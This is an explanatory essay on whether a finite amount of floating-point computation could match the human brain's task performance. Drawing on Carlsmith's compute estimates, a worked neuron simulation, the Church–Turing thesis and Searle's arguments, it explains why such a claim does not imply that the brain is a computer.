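# Whether enough floating-point computation could match the human brain's task performance, and why this does not imply that the brain is a computer

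## What is being claimed

Since at least the 1980s, researchers have tried to estimate how fast a computer would have to be to do what a human brain does. The roboticist Hans Moravec made one estimate in 1988 based on how the retina works, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later made several. The estimates differ widely, but they all rest on the assumption that some finite number of floating-point operations per second, with the right software, is enough to match the human brain's task performance. This assumption, called the replication claim in this report, concerns which outputs follow from which inputs, so a person can accept it while holding that the brain works nothing like a computer.

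Most of the definitions below come from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), which sets out the terms of the claim more carefully than most work on the subject. Joseph Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, wrote the study for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, after consulting more than 30 experts.

### Floating-point operations

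A computer stores a floating-point number as a string of significant digits and an exponent, much as in scientific notation. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers. To add 1,500 and 250, stored as 1.5 × 10³ and 2.5 × 10², the machine first rewrites the smaller number as 0.25 × 10³ so that the exponents match, then adds the digits to get 1.75 × 10³. The whole addition counts as one FLOP. Real machines use powers of two instead of ten. They store each number in a fixed number of binary digits (bits), commonly 32, and round off whatever does not fit.

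The FLOP is a convenient unit for counting computation, but each one involves many smaller events in a chip. Carlsmith cites circuit designs that need more than 20,000 transistors to multiply two 32-bit numbers. FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures how quickly a machine performs these operations. The V100, a graphics processor that cost roughly $10,000 in 2020, performs up to about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

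### Tasks

By a task Carlsmith means a specified relation between inputs and outputs. To perform the task is to produce the right kind of output for each input, whatever happens in between. He gives three examples:

- read an English description of a complex software problem and, within an hour, output code that solves it;
- read a randomly chosen paper submitted to the journal *Nature* and, within a week, output a review about as good as an average peer reviewer's;
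- read newly written problems for the Putnam, a notoriously hard mathematics competition for undergraduates, and, within six hours, output answers that would earn a perfect score.

Carlsmith chose the first two before OpenAI published the results of GPT-3, its 2020 language model, so he did not have today's systems in mind.

Each of these examples has a deadline, so the claim concerns a rate. A machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s can do 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour, and a method that needs more than that fails the software task even if it would eventually succeed. Each example also allows many correct outputs. Two competent reviewers of the same paper will write different reviews, and the same reviewer might write a different one on another day. A machine matches the performance if its review is good enough, whether or not it can predict what a particular person would have written.

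The tasks are cognitive. Carlsmith does not define "cognitive", but he excludes tasks specific to the brain's biological material. He also assumes that someone could specify each task precisely, but he does not try to, because the details make little difference to his argument.

The claim is that there is a number F such that, for any task T that a human brain can perform, F FLOP/s is enough to perform T. The same F must be enough for each task taken separately, so the machine need not be a "superbrain" with the skills of both the best human physicist and the best human novelist. As a stand-in for F, Carlsmith often uses the FLOP/s needed to run a task-functional model, his term for a computational model that replicates the task performance of a generic human brain.

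Carlsmith treats human brains as "generic" because they are alike at the level of precision he works with, even though very few could earn a perfect Putnam score. He cites reports that neuron numbers vary by around 10 to 50 percent within a species and that normal human brains vary as much as twofold in size. Estimates of F come in powers of ten, so a factor of two makes little difference. This is reasonable for hardware, but it assumes that a mathematician's advantage lies mostly in how the brain is organised and trained, and hardly at all in how much raw processing power it has.

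"Enough" here means that F is a sufficient budget, though a much smaller one might also do. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith's shorter summary of the same work, explains this with an analogy. Suppose you want to build a brick bridge over a river and wonder whether you have enough bricks. The only bridge you know of is an old one. If it is brick, you can count the bricks. If it is steel, you can try to work out how many bricks could do the same job as that much steel. Either way, you may become confident that 100,000 bricks will suffice without knowing how few a clever engineer would need. There is also no obvious answer to how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to. Carlsmith thinks the same problem applies to the phrase "the FLOP/s equivalent to the brain", which people often use but seldom define.

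### Neurons, spikes and synapses

The human brain has roughly 100 billion neurons, cells specialised for sending and receiving electrical and chemical signals. Carlsmith cites a 2009 count by Azevedo and colleagues, which found an average of 86 billion neurons in adult men and about as many other brain cells.

A typical neuron has a cell body, branches called dendrites that receive signals, and a long fibre called an axon that carries signals away. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep the concentrations of charged particles different inside and outside the cell, which produces a voltage across the membrane called the membrane potential. At rest it is around −70 millivolts. If incoming signals raise it to a threshold of around −55 millivolts, channels in the membrane open, charged particles flow in, and the voltage jumps briefly. This jump, called a spike or action potential, travels down the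 axon.

At the end of the axon the spike reaches synapses, the junctions with other cells, where it can trigger the release of chemicals called neurotransmitters. These drift across a narrow gap and bind to receptors on the receiving neuron. This slightly raises or lowers that neuron's membrane potential, making it more or less likely to fire. Modellers often summarise the expected size of this effect in a single number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with the history of activity on both sides of the synapse, and these changes are a large part of what neuroscientists mean by learning at the level of cells.

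Synapses are harder to count than neurons. Most of the estimates Carlsmith found were between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses per neuron on average, and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ in total. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but spikes use energy, and he concludes from the brain's energy consumption that the average is probably only 0.1 to 1 spike per second.

This sketch leaves out a good deal. Neurons also release chemicals that spread widely and act on groups of cells, some neurons exchange current directly through electrical synapses, and non-neuronal cells called glia seem to help process information. Spikes are traditionally treated as all-or-nothing, but the membrane potential varies continuously, and in some neurons this variation affects what the next cell receives. Scientists don't yet know how much of this detail a task-functional model would have to include, and the size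 of F depends on the answer.

### What the claim assumes and what it leaves out

Carlsmith's version of the claim requires the machine to have the right software, enough memory to store what it needs, and enough bandwidth to move information to where the arithmetic happens. He counts trained neural networks as software, along with hand-written programs, and repeats that such software "may be very hard to create". These are serious requirements in practice. Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a large brain simulation in the 2000s, lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store all the synaptic weights, so he had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith assumes there is enough memory and bandwidth in order to isolate the arithmetic, so we can't tell from F alone whether a given real computer would be sufficient.

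He assumes generous amounts of the machine's other resources, such as memory, but rules out extreme abundance. With unlimited memory, a machine could store a look-up table listing a good output for every possible input. It would then need hardly any arithmetic, and a sufficient budget of FLOP/s would mean little. He also considers only non-quantum computers.

The largest condition is the replication claim itself, that sufficiently powerful computers can in principle perform the tasks. Carlsmith assumes this and says he will not defend it. He notes that the assumption is widely shared among scientists and others, and names some people who reject it. He then estimates how large F is, given that F exists. His estimates, however well they agree with one another, are not an argument that F exists.

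Carlsmith's notion of task performance excludes phenomenal consciousness (whether there is anything it is like to be the system), moral patienthood (whether its interests count morally) and personal identity (whether it would be the same person as some biological human). He excludes these properties only to the extent that they consist in something other than an input-output relation, so a philosopher who thinks that being conscious is a matter of responding in the right ways would include consciousness. Carlsmith takes no side on that view, and he leaves open whether a machine that does everything a brain can do would also have these properties.

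The claim is also limited to the brain's part in a task. Many human tasks need hands, eyes and legs, or rely on processing outside the skull. A computer that matched the brain's contribution to playing the violin would turn incoming nerve signals into suitable outgoing ones, but it would still need hands, or a substitute for them, to play.

The claim is that some quantity of arithmetic yields outputs as good as the brain's, not that the brain itself does arithmetic. Carlsmith writes that his estimates do not require the brain to carry out anything like FLOPs, or to be built like a computer in any other way. The brain could produce its outputs through unfamiliar processes.

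In Carlsmith's example, a person who multiplies two 32-bit numbers mentally uses a great many spikes and a fair amount of energy to do what a computer does in one FLOP. The number of neural events is therefore not a direct measure of the arithmetic a task requires. He adds that evolution did not shape the brain to multiply large numbers, and that recognising a predator or food would be a fairer test of its abilities.

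### Three questions

Discussions of brains and computers often confuse three questions that have separate answers: whether arithmetic can match the brain's performance, whether the brain itself computes, and whether a machine that matched the brain's performance would have a mind.

The first two are easy to confuse. The EA Forum, a discussion site associated with the effective altruism movement, has a reference entry that defines the brain's computational power as how many operations a typical adult's brain performs in a given time. Under that definition, the brain performs operations, and only their number is in question. But Carlsmith points out that an operation is just an input-output step that someone treats as basic for an analysis. Far more ion channels open and close in the brain each second than spikes pass through synapses, and nothing in the brain makes either of these the true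 unit. Asking how many FLOP/s the brain performs is no clearer. A synapse could reasonably be said to add something to the next cell's voltage, but other biological processes may not correspond to any single arithmetical step, and a modeller would need several FLOPs to capture them.

Topper (2023), in *Is the Human Brain a Computer?*, relays the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's argument that planets orbit stars without solving differential equations, and soap bubbles settle into a shape of least surface area without minimising an integral. An astronomer can still use a computer to work out where a planet will be. Describing something well with arithmetic is therefore no evidence that it does arithmetic. In the same way, a person can accept that enough floating-point computation could match the brain's task performance and deny that the brain is a computer. The opposite view is at least coherent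 too, since a brain might compute by some physical means that digital arithmetic could not keep up with.

Whether a machine could have a mind is also a separate question. Someone convinced that no silicon machine could ever feel anything can still expect one to write a good review of a *Nature* paper, because the quality of the review depends on its text.

### Possible in principle, and findable

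Forecasters ask the first question because the consequences they care about depend on what machines can do. Open Philanthropy wanted to know when AI systems might perform human tasks so that it could decide on grants aimed at the risks of advanced AI. Carlsmith notes that, for this purpose, it doesn't matter whether the systems resemble brains. Moravec and Kurzweil had used brain estimates to forecast when computers would become fast enough. Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra instead wanted them as an input for estimating when it would become feasible to train various kinds of AI system.

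The replication claim alone is not much help in judging whether people could produce such a system. Some program running on a given number of FLOP/s could do the tasks even if nobody were able to write or train it. Training can also take far more computation than running the trained system. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, uses about 10¹⁰ FLOPs to classify one picture, but its training took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as many. Training can require many examples too. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, trained on around five million games. Data can be as scarce as computing power, and nobody can predict with much confidence which abilities a given course of training will produce.

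Whether a system can be found also depends on the search method and the resources available. Carlsmith distinguishes systems that humans will build from those they could build with specified resources, those that a particular training procedure would find, and those that a search like biological evolution would find. Each has its own FLOP/s requirement, which may be far above the theoretical minimum. He thinks the most useful number for forecasting is how many FLOP/s the first human-built systems will use, but that number does not follow from the replication claim.

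The claim could be true, and the hardware could already exist, even if no one is close to building a system that matches the brain's task performance. Carlsmith thought in 2020 that computers with enough FLOP/s probably existed already. He compared this to knowing that superintelligent aliens could build such a system using our computers, which would give very little indication of when humans will.

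## Why arithmetic could reproduce what a brain does

Carlsmith assumes that a sufficient number of FLOP/s exists and goes on to estimate it. The usual reason for believing this is that the brain is physical, physics is mathematical, and computers can do the mathematics. Put so briefly, the argument runs several assumptions together. Written out, it has four premises:

1. The brain's part in a task is a physical process.
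2. Equations can describe the behaviour of that process, as far as it matters to the task.
3. Finite arithmetic can approximate the solutions of those equations as closely as the task requires.
4. Tasks tolerate small errors.

If all four are true, a program can solve the equations in time steps short enough that its outputs are as good as the brain's. Each step takes a finite number of operations and each second contains a finite number of steps, so a finite number of FLOP/s is enough to run the program as fast as the brain works. Because the program models the brain rather than any particular task, the same number is enough for every task the brain can do.

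### Support for the premises

The evidence that the brain's contribution is physical comes mostly from biology. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) points out that every organ appears to be a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws, and he sees no reason to treat the brain as an exception. The main alternative is a strong form of Cartesian dualism, on which something nonphysical plays a substantial part in producing behaviour. Chalmers is sympathetic to some kinds of dualism about consciousness but finds little evidence for this one. Accepting that the brain's contribution is physical does not require materialism, because someone can accept it and still think experience is nonphysical, provided that experience does not affect the brain's outputs.

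The premise about equations is easiest to defend at the level of atoms and molecules, where physicists have well-tested laws. Nobody could calculate a whole brain's behavior from those laws, so neuroscientists write equations for coarser quantities such as voltages, currents and chemical concentrations. Experiments have not yet settled which of these coarser equations capture everything that matters to a task. The premise requires only that adequate equations exist, not that anyone has found them.

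For most equations that describe physical systems, no formula gives the system's state at an arbitrary later time, so scientists calculate a series of approximate states, each from the one before. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, calls this perhaps the most popular form of scientific modelling today, and notes that mathematicians can often prove how large the error will be. Some models use no such equations and instead divide space into cells, updating each cell by a rule that depends on its neighbours.

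Piccinini is nonetheless sceptical of the general claim that a computer can approximate any physical system. The claim is trivial if any approximation counts, however poor. Under a strict standard, he thinks it is far from true, because of randomness, chaos and the possibility of physical processes that no computer could follow. He says the accuracy required depends on the modeller's purpose. Here the purpose is to match the brain's task performance, so the arithmetic only has to approximate the brain well enough to do that. A program that reviews a paper, for example, need not predict every spike in a particular reviewer's brain.

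Tasks tolerate errors partly because they accept many different outputs, as with the two reviewers who write different but equally good reviews. The philosopher Ned Block gives another reason in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block imagines a thin surface that covers all your sense organs and rounds off every stimulus, so that an intensity of 0.111… units reaches you as 0.11. He argues that if the rounding is fine enough, it will make no difference to your mind or behaviour. He had heard that a similar conclusion holds for any physical system with inputs and outputs, since none can amplify a signal without limit, but he admitted he did not know enough physics to pursue the point. His argument concerns errors at the senses, but a simulation also makes small internal errors at every step, and whether these stay small depends on the equations.

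Chalmers offers a shorter argument, which he calls the emulation argument. Its premises are that the human brain is a machine, that we will be able to emulate this machine within centuries, and that if we emulate it, there will be AI, by which he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. He concludes that there will be AI within centuries, unless something such as a disaster or a decision not to build it prevents this. To emulate the brain is to simulate its internal processes in enough detail to replicate "approximate patterns of behavior".

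The two arguments overlap a good deal. Chalmers supports his claim about emulation by saying that one can simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely, and can emulate any machine that way. This combines the premises about equations and arithmetic, and the word "approximate" in his definition covers the tolerance of errors. He also stipulates that intelligence is measured by behaviour, which sets aside objections about whether an emulation would really understand anything. The definition of task performance has the same effect.

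Chalmers predicts that people will build such a system, so his argument depends on a premise about human capacities that the replication claim does not need. However, he leaves open what kind of machine it will be. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that, even if Penrose is right, engineers might build artificial systems that use the same processes. That reply defends his prediction but not the replication claim, because such a machine would not work by floating-point arithmetic.

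### One neuron, worked through

A simplified model that neuroscientists often use, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, shows what it means to follow the equations. The model treats the cell membrane as a leaky store of electric charge. Input raises the membrane potential, V, and the leak pulls it back towards its resting value. When V reaches the threshold, the modeller records a spike and resets V. Between spikes, V obeys the equation

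τ × dV/dt = (V_rest − V) + D

Here dV/dt is the rate at which V changes, and τ is the time constant, which determines how quickly V responds. D is the drive, the amount by which a steady input would eventually raise V above rest if the neuron never fired. For example, a neuron might have a time constant of 20 milliseconds (ms), a resting potential of −70 millivolts (mV), a threshold of −55 mV and a constant drive of 20 mV. Starting from rest, V climbs towards −50 mV and crosses the threshold on the way.

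This equation is simple enough to have an exact solution, which makes it possible to check the approximation:

V(t) = −70 + 20 × (1 − e^(−t/20)), with t in milliseconds

The threshold is 15 mV above rest, so the neuron fires when 20 × (1 − e^(−t/20)) = 15. This gives e^(−t/20) = 1/4, so t = 20 ln 4, or about 27.7 ms.

A program can reach nearly the same answer without the formula. It treats the rate of change as constant during a short time step, Δt, updates V, and repeats:

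new V = V + (Δt/τ) × (V_rest − V + D)

With steps of 1 ms, Δt/τ is 0.05. At the start the bracket equals 20, so V rises by 1 mV to −69 mV. The bracket is now 19, so V rises by 0.95 mV to −68.05 mV, and the next step takes it to about −67.15 mV. After 27 steps V is −55.007 mV, just short of the threshold. The 28th step takes V past the threshold, and the program records a spike at 28 ms. With steps of 0.1 ms, V crosses the threshold at the 277th step, or 27.7 ms.

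| | Exact solution | 1 ms steps | 0.1 ms steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| V after 10 ms | −62.13 mV | −61.97 mV | −62.12 mV |
| V after 20 ms | −57.36 mV | −57.17 mV | −57.34 mV |
| Time to threshold | 27.73 ms | 28 ms | 27.7 ms |
| FLOPs to threshold | none needed for stepping | about 140 | about 1,400 |

Each step takes about 5 FLOPs. The bracket takes one subtraction and one addition, the factor Δt/τ takes one multiplication, updating V takes another addition, and comparing V with the threshold amounts to another subtraction. Running the program in real time takes about 5,000 FLOP/s with the longer steps and 50,000 FLOP/s with the shorter ones. Scaling this up to a whole brain takes more than multiplying by the number of neurons, because a model must also handle the synapses.

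Ten times as much arithmetic makes the error in V about ten times smaller. Rounding adds very little error. Near −70, a 32-bit floating-point number is accurate to about 0.000004, so 277 roundings could shift V by roughly a thousandth of a millivolt at most. The leak also shrinks any error in V by a fixed proportion at every later step, whereas in chaotic systems small errors grow.

Whether an error of 0.3 ms matters depends on how other cells use the spike. If the drive continues and V returns to rest immediately after each spike, the exact solution gives 36 spikes in the first second and the 1 ms version gives 35. A circuit that responds to the average firing rate would behave almost identically in both cases, but one that compares arrival times to within a fraction of a millisecond, as some circuits do when locating a sound, would need the shorter steps.

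Changing the step size cannot correct a mistake in the equation. The leaky integrate-and-fire model omits the shape of the spike, the variety of ion channels and the branching of the dendrites. If a task depends on any of these, the modeller needs a better equation, which will probably have more variables and require more FLOPs per step. The premise about equations and the premise about arithmetic can therefore fail independently. A simulation may be useless because it solves the wrong equation, however accurately, or because it solves the right one too crudely.

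The neuron need not do any of this arithmetic, just as a planet can orbit without solving differential equations. The neuron stores no value of Δt/τ, and its state does not change in discrete steps.

### Matching the outputs without copying the brain

Simulating the equations that describe the brain may be a wasteful way to match its performance. The replication claim requires only equally good outputs, so a quite different system could also satisfy it. Two well-known results show that such systems exist in principle, but neither gives a realistic estimate of their size.

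In 1989 George Cybenko, in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, and Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, proved what mathematicians now call universal approximation theorems. They concern simple artificial neural networks. Such a network takes a list of n input numbers, x, and passes it to N units. Each unit multiplies the inputs by its own weights, adds the results together with a constant, and applies an S-shaped function, σ. The output is a weighted sum of what the units produce:

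G(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N)

Cybenko proved that for any continuous function f of n inputs, each between 0 and 1, and any error ε greater than zero, some network of this form has an output within ε of f(x) for every allowed x. His proof requires σ to be continuous and to level off at 0 on one side and 1 on the other. Hornik and his colleagues allowed σ to have jumps, as long as it never decreases. They also covered discontinuous functions, but with a weaker guarantee that the network will be badly wrong only on a set of inputs with very small probability.

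These theorems require a fixed number of inputs, each bounded in size, whereas what a person says next depends on everything they have seen and remembered. For a task with a deadline, one could represent the relevant history as a long list of numbers and treat the list as a single input. The network would then need roughly 2n FLOPs for each of its N units, plus a few for σ, so the total would be finite.

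The theorems give no useful value for N. One crude construction divides the range of each input into ten parts and assigns separate units to every combination. With only 100 inputs there are 10¹⁰⁰ combinations, and a small photograph would supply thousands of inputs. Networks that exploit regularities in a task can be far smaller, but this depends on the task, and the theorems do not establish it. They show that a suitable network is possible in principle, but not that any training procedure would find the right weights, or how many examples it would need.

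Block's look-up table is simpler still. He imagined a machine that holds a typed conversation lasting up to an hour. Since people type at a limited speed with a limited set of characters, the number of possible conversations is finite. A large team keeps every conversation in which the second speaker's replies are all sensible, perhaps by imagining what a particular person would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out the reply. After each new sentence, it does the same with the conversations that match everything typed so far. In a variant, the team stores a tree with one sensible reply to each thing the person might say.

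Block used the machine to argue that behaving intelligently is not enough to be intelligent. He thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers had thought of every clever remark in advance. His objection doesn't affect the replication claim, because the machine's replies are still as good as a person's. He argued that the same method could control a robot, because finely rounded sense data would also allow only finitely many possible histories in a given time.

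The table would be too large to build. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) calculated how many entries it would need if each remark were limited to 500 characters. With 95 printable characters, there are about 7 × 10⁹⁸⁸ possible remarks, almost all of them gibberish. He then restricted the person mostly to the 10,000 most common English words, with small allowances for new words and punctuation, which left about 3 × 10³⁶⁷ possible remarks in a single turn. He estimated the volume of the observable universe at about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, a Planck length being far smaller than any known particle. The table for one turn would not fit in the universe even if each entry took up only one cubic Planck length. Over fifty turns, the number of possible sequences exceeds 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰.

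Block knew that the table would be absurdly large. McDermott quotes a passage in which Block suggests that it might exist in a part of the universe where matter is infinitely divisible, with creatures the size of electrons to do the recording. Block needed only a logical possibility, but forecasting requires more than that, so Carlsmith rules out extreme abundance of memory.

If a bounded task has a finite number of possible inputs, a table could list a good output for each, so some machine could match the brain on that task whatever kind of process produces the brain's own answers. A simulation that follows the brain's equations is much more realistic than such a table because the arithmetic it needs grows much more slowly. Doubling the length of a conversation roughly doubles the arithmetic needed to simulate it, but roughly squares the number of entries in the table.

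### The Church–Turing thesis

The Church–Turing thesis, which dates from 1936, does not settle whether computers can match the brain, though people who think they can sometimes appeal to it. The logicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing wanted to make precise the idea of a method that a person can carry out by rote. The philosopher Jack Copeland explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997, revised 2023) that logicians call a method "effective" if it has a finite number of exact instructions, gives the desired result in a finite number of steps, needs only paper and pencil, and demands no insight or ingenuity. Long multiplication is an example.

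Turing described an imaginary machine that follows a finite set of rules to read and write symbols one at a time on an endless tape. The Church–Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can compute any function whose values can be found by an effective method, meaning a step-by-step procedure that requires no insight to follow. An ordinary digital computer with enough memory can compute anything a Turing machine can. If every brain process were an effective method, the thesis would strongly support the claim that arithmetic could reproduce what a brain does.

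But the thesis concerns people calculating on paper, and in 1936 the word "computer" still meant a person with that job. Turing argued that such a person has only finitely many relevantly different states of mind, and that written instructions could replace each one. Piccinini points out that this reasoning applies to someone following written rules. It gives no reason to think that a brain doing something else, such as recognising a face, has only finitely many states. The usual mathematical descriptions of neurons allow infinitely many.

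Many philosophers have nevertheless drawn conclusions about brains from the thesis. John Searle wrote in 1992 that, given Church's thesis, it follows "trivially" that a digital computer can simulate the operations of the brain. Paul and Patricia Churchland wrote in 1990 that a computer with the right program and enough memory and time could compute "any rule-governed input–output function". Piccinini replies that the Churchlands' claim is false on any ordinary understanding of "rule-governed". If all possible Turing machines are numbered, we can define a function that equals 1 for a number if the corresponding machine eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. This rule is definite, but no Turing machine can compute the function for every number.

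Copeland calls this kind of mistake the Church–Turing fallacy. The Church–Turing thesis does support the conclusion that if the brain follows an effective procedure, a Turing machine can carry out the same procedure. Whether the brain follows such a procedure is an empirical question.

#### The physical version

The argument requires a claim about physical systems. In 1980 the logician Robin Gandy separated Turing's thesis from the claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever any machine can calculate, which he called Thesis M. He noticed that Thesis M fails for some imaginary machines that obey Newton's laws, whose rigid rods can be any length and whose messengers can travel at any speed. He then argued that it holds for a large class of more realistic machines. A Turing machine can calculate the behaviour of any machine that is deterministic, works in discrete steps, and has a minimum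 size for its parts and a maximum speed for its signals. His argument allows many parts to work at the same time, as neurons do, but Gandy was clear that it does not cover machines whose quantities vary continuously.

In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a broader principle, that a universal computing machine "operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate every finitely realisable physical system. He thought a Turing machine could not do this, because it cannot pass through a continuous range of states as a classical physical system can, so he proposed a universal quantum computer instead. Copeland and the philosopher Oron Shagrir have since formulated a version that avoids this problem because the simulation need not be perfect. According to what they call the Deutsch–Wolfram thesis, which is also named after the physicist Stephen Wolfram, a universal Turing machine can simulate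 every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy.

Applied to the brain, this version of the thesis would supply most of what the premises about equations and arithmetic require, but it is much less certain than the original. According to Copeland's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether it is true is an open question that depends on the laws of physics. In 1981 the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that the ordinary equation for waves in three dimensions can produce behaviour that would violate it, even from starting conditions that a computer can calculate. Nobody knows whether those starting conditions could occur in nature. Other possible counterexamples involve machines that use the slowing of time by gravity to let one observer, in effect, receive the result of an endless computation.

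The replication claim can hold despite many of these counterexamples, because it concerns only the task performance of brains. A machine near a black hole might refute the general thesis without making any difference to what happens in the brain. Piccinini, who is critical of arguments from the Church–Turing thesis, sees little reason to believe that neural mechanisms have access to the exotic resources such machines would need. To threaten the replication claim, a critic would have to show that some uncomputable process occurs in the brain and that task performance depends on it. Even then, if the task had a finite number of possible inputs, some enormous table would list the right outputs, so the critic would have shown only that no machine of reasonable size could do the task.

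Even the physical thesis does not determine the size of F. A computer might simulate a system accurately but take a billion years for each second of the system's behavior. The extended Church–Turing thesis is a separate conjecture about speed. In one version, if any device can compute a function in time T, a Turing machine can do so in time T raised to some fixed power. Quantum computers may be a counterexample, and even if the thesis holds, raising T to a fixed power can mean a very large slowdown. To find out whether affordable hardware could match the brain, we have to examine the brain's mechanisms and estimate how much computation it would take to model them.

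Piccinini raises another objection to using the physical thesis to defend the view that the mind is computational. The thesis applies to all physical systems alike, so it cannot identify anything special about how minds work. This is a serious problem for anyone using the thesis to explain thought, but it does not affect the replication claim, which does not require the brain to compute.

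## How this differs from saying that the brain is a computer

The philosopher John Searle separated simulating a brain from being a computer in his 1990 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* He asked:

1. whether the brain is itself a digital computer;
2. whether the mind is a program;
3. whether a digital computer could simulate what the brain does.

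He thought the answer to the third question was obviously yes. A computer can simulate a brain in the same sense that it can simulate the weather or the New York stock market, because it can simulate anything that can be described precisely enough as a set of steps. He called this view Weak AI. Whether the brain's operations can be described that way depends on the premises about equations and arithmetic, so his answer does too. Weak AI is close to the replication claim but stronger, since a machine could match the brain's outputs without simulating its operations.

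Searle answered no to the second question, relying on the Chinese Room, a thought experiment he had published in 1980. In it, a person who knows no Chinese works through the steps of a program for understanding Chinese and still doesn't understand a word. A program consists of rules for handling symbols according to their form, and Searle argued that such rules can never by themselves give the symbols a meaning. He was attacking the view that having a mind is nothing more than having the right program, which he called Strong AI.

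Most of the address is about the first question, whether the brain is a digital computer. He said that this question has no clear sense, rather than answering no, and compared it to asking whether the brain is an abacus or a book.

### The argument that observers assign computation

Searle starts from the usual definition of a digital computer as something that manipulates 0s and 1s. In a laptop, the 0s and 1s are voltages that engineers treat as 0 and 1, and they could have used something else. Ned Block described logic gates built from cats, mice and cheese, and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn suggested using a flock of trained pigeons. By this definition, a computer only needs states that someone can label as 0s and 1s, whereas a carburettor has to produce a particular physical effect, so it can be made of different metals but not of pigeons.

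According to Searle, it follows that everything is a computer. He said that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern of molecular movements in the wall must match the structure of that program. The more serious consequence, he thought, is that no physical fact makes anything a symbol. An object found in nature might be shaped like a chair, but it functions as a chair only for someone who uses it as one. Similarly, a pattern in the brain might match a program, but calling it a computation adds an interpretation from outside. A laptop's user supplies that interpretation, but a brain has no user unless we imagine a small person inside it reading the results.

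According to most of the replies, not every match between states is good enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* uses the example of a rock warming in the morning sun, whose temperature rises from T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If we label T and T+2 as 0 and the other two temperatures as 1, the rock goes through the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, as does an electronic switch that keeps reversing its own output. But the switch would move to 1 whenever it was at 0, whereas a rock at temperature T in the evening would cool down. David Chalmers and Jack Copeland both argue that a real computer must also behave the right way in circumstances that don't actually arise. Copeland adds that the labels are illegitimate because someone chose the computation first and then grouped the rock's states to fit it.

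Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini proposed a stricter test in 2024. It requires that we can learn exactly as much about the course of the computation from a system's computational state as from its exact physical state. The rock fails this test because we can tell from its exact temperature whether it is at the first 0 or the second, but we can't tell from the label "0".

These replies answer the wall example, but Searle anticipated them. He granted that a tighter definition of computation could probably avoid the conclusion that everything is a computer, but insisted that someone would still have to assign the symbols. A better answer to this second point starts from his own view that hearts pump blood whether or not anyone describes them as pumps. If a heart's function can be to pump blood, the function of some parts of the brain could be to transform signals in certain ways, and no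 user would be needed. Searle would reply that pumping is a physical effect and handling symbols is not. The dispute then depends on whether anyone can define computation without mentioning symbols, which Piccinini has tried to do.

The claim that enough floating-point computation could match the brain's task performance does not depend on whether Searle or his critics are right. If Searle is right, calling the brain a computer adds nothing to a physical description of it, but a simulation needs only that description. If his critics are right, the brain may well compute, but we would still have to find out whether floating-point arithmetic can match what it does.

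### Why neither claim implies the other

A weather program can simulate a hurricane, but nobody concludes from this that the hurricane runs a program. Searle pointed out that his word processor simulated an old-fashioned typewriter better than any AI program simulated the brain, and that nobody takes this to show that typewriters work by word processing. Corey Maley, a philosopher of computation, writes in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation* (2023) that nearly everything can be simulated on a computer, but a computational explanation appeals to computations that the system itself literally performs.

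The point applies to reasoning as well as to physical processes. Colombo and Piccinini warn in *The Computational Theory of Mind* (2023) that showing how a Turing machine can mimic logical inference does not show that people reason the way a Turing machine operates. The claim that people reason this way is much stronger, and Colombo and Piccinini doubt that most of the figures who tried to mechanise reasoning, such as Leibniz and Babbage, meant to make it.

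People who argue about AI often miss this difference. In a 2009 blog post for The New Atlantis, Ari Schulman wrote that all research on AI and brain emulation starts from the premise that the mind is a computer. The physicist Mark Gubrud replied in the comments that the brain is obviously not any type of digital computer, but that this doesn't show that a digital computer couldn't simulate it. He asked whether a jet engine is a Turing machine, and whether a computer can simulate a jet engine. Schulman answered that if a computer can simulate the mind correctly, then the mind must be a computable function, which some Turing machine can represent. He added that he had not meant that the brain contains such a machine. With that concession, his premise is only about which outputs follow from which inputs, so AI researchers can accept it without believing that the brain is a computer.

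The implication also fails in the other direction, because something could be a computer even if floating-point computation could not match it. In 1989 the mathematician Lenore Blum and her colleagues described idealised machines that add, multiply and compare real numbers exactly, even numbers with infinitely many digits. Suppose one of these machines contains a constant between 0 and 1 whose nth binary digit records whether the nth Turing machine ever stops. By reading off the digits, it could compute a function that no Turing machine can. A 32-bit floating-point number keeps 24 significant binary digits, so it would hold only roughly the first 24 answers. Longer numbers would hold more, but no program could work out what all the digits should be.

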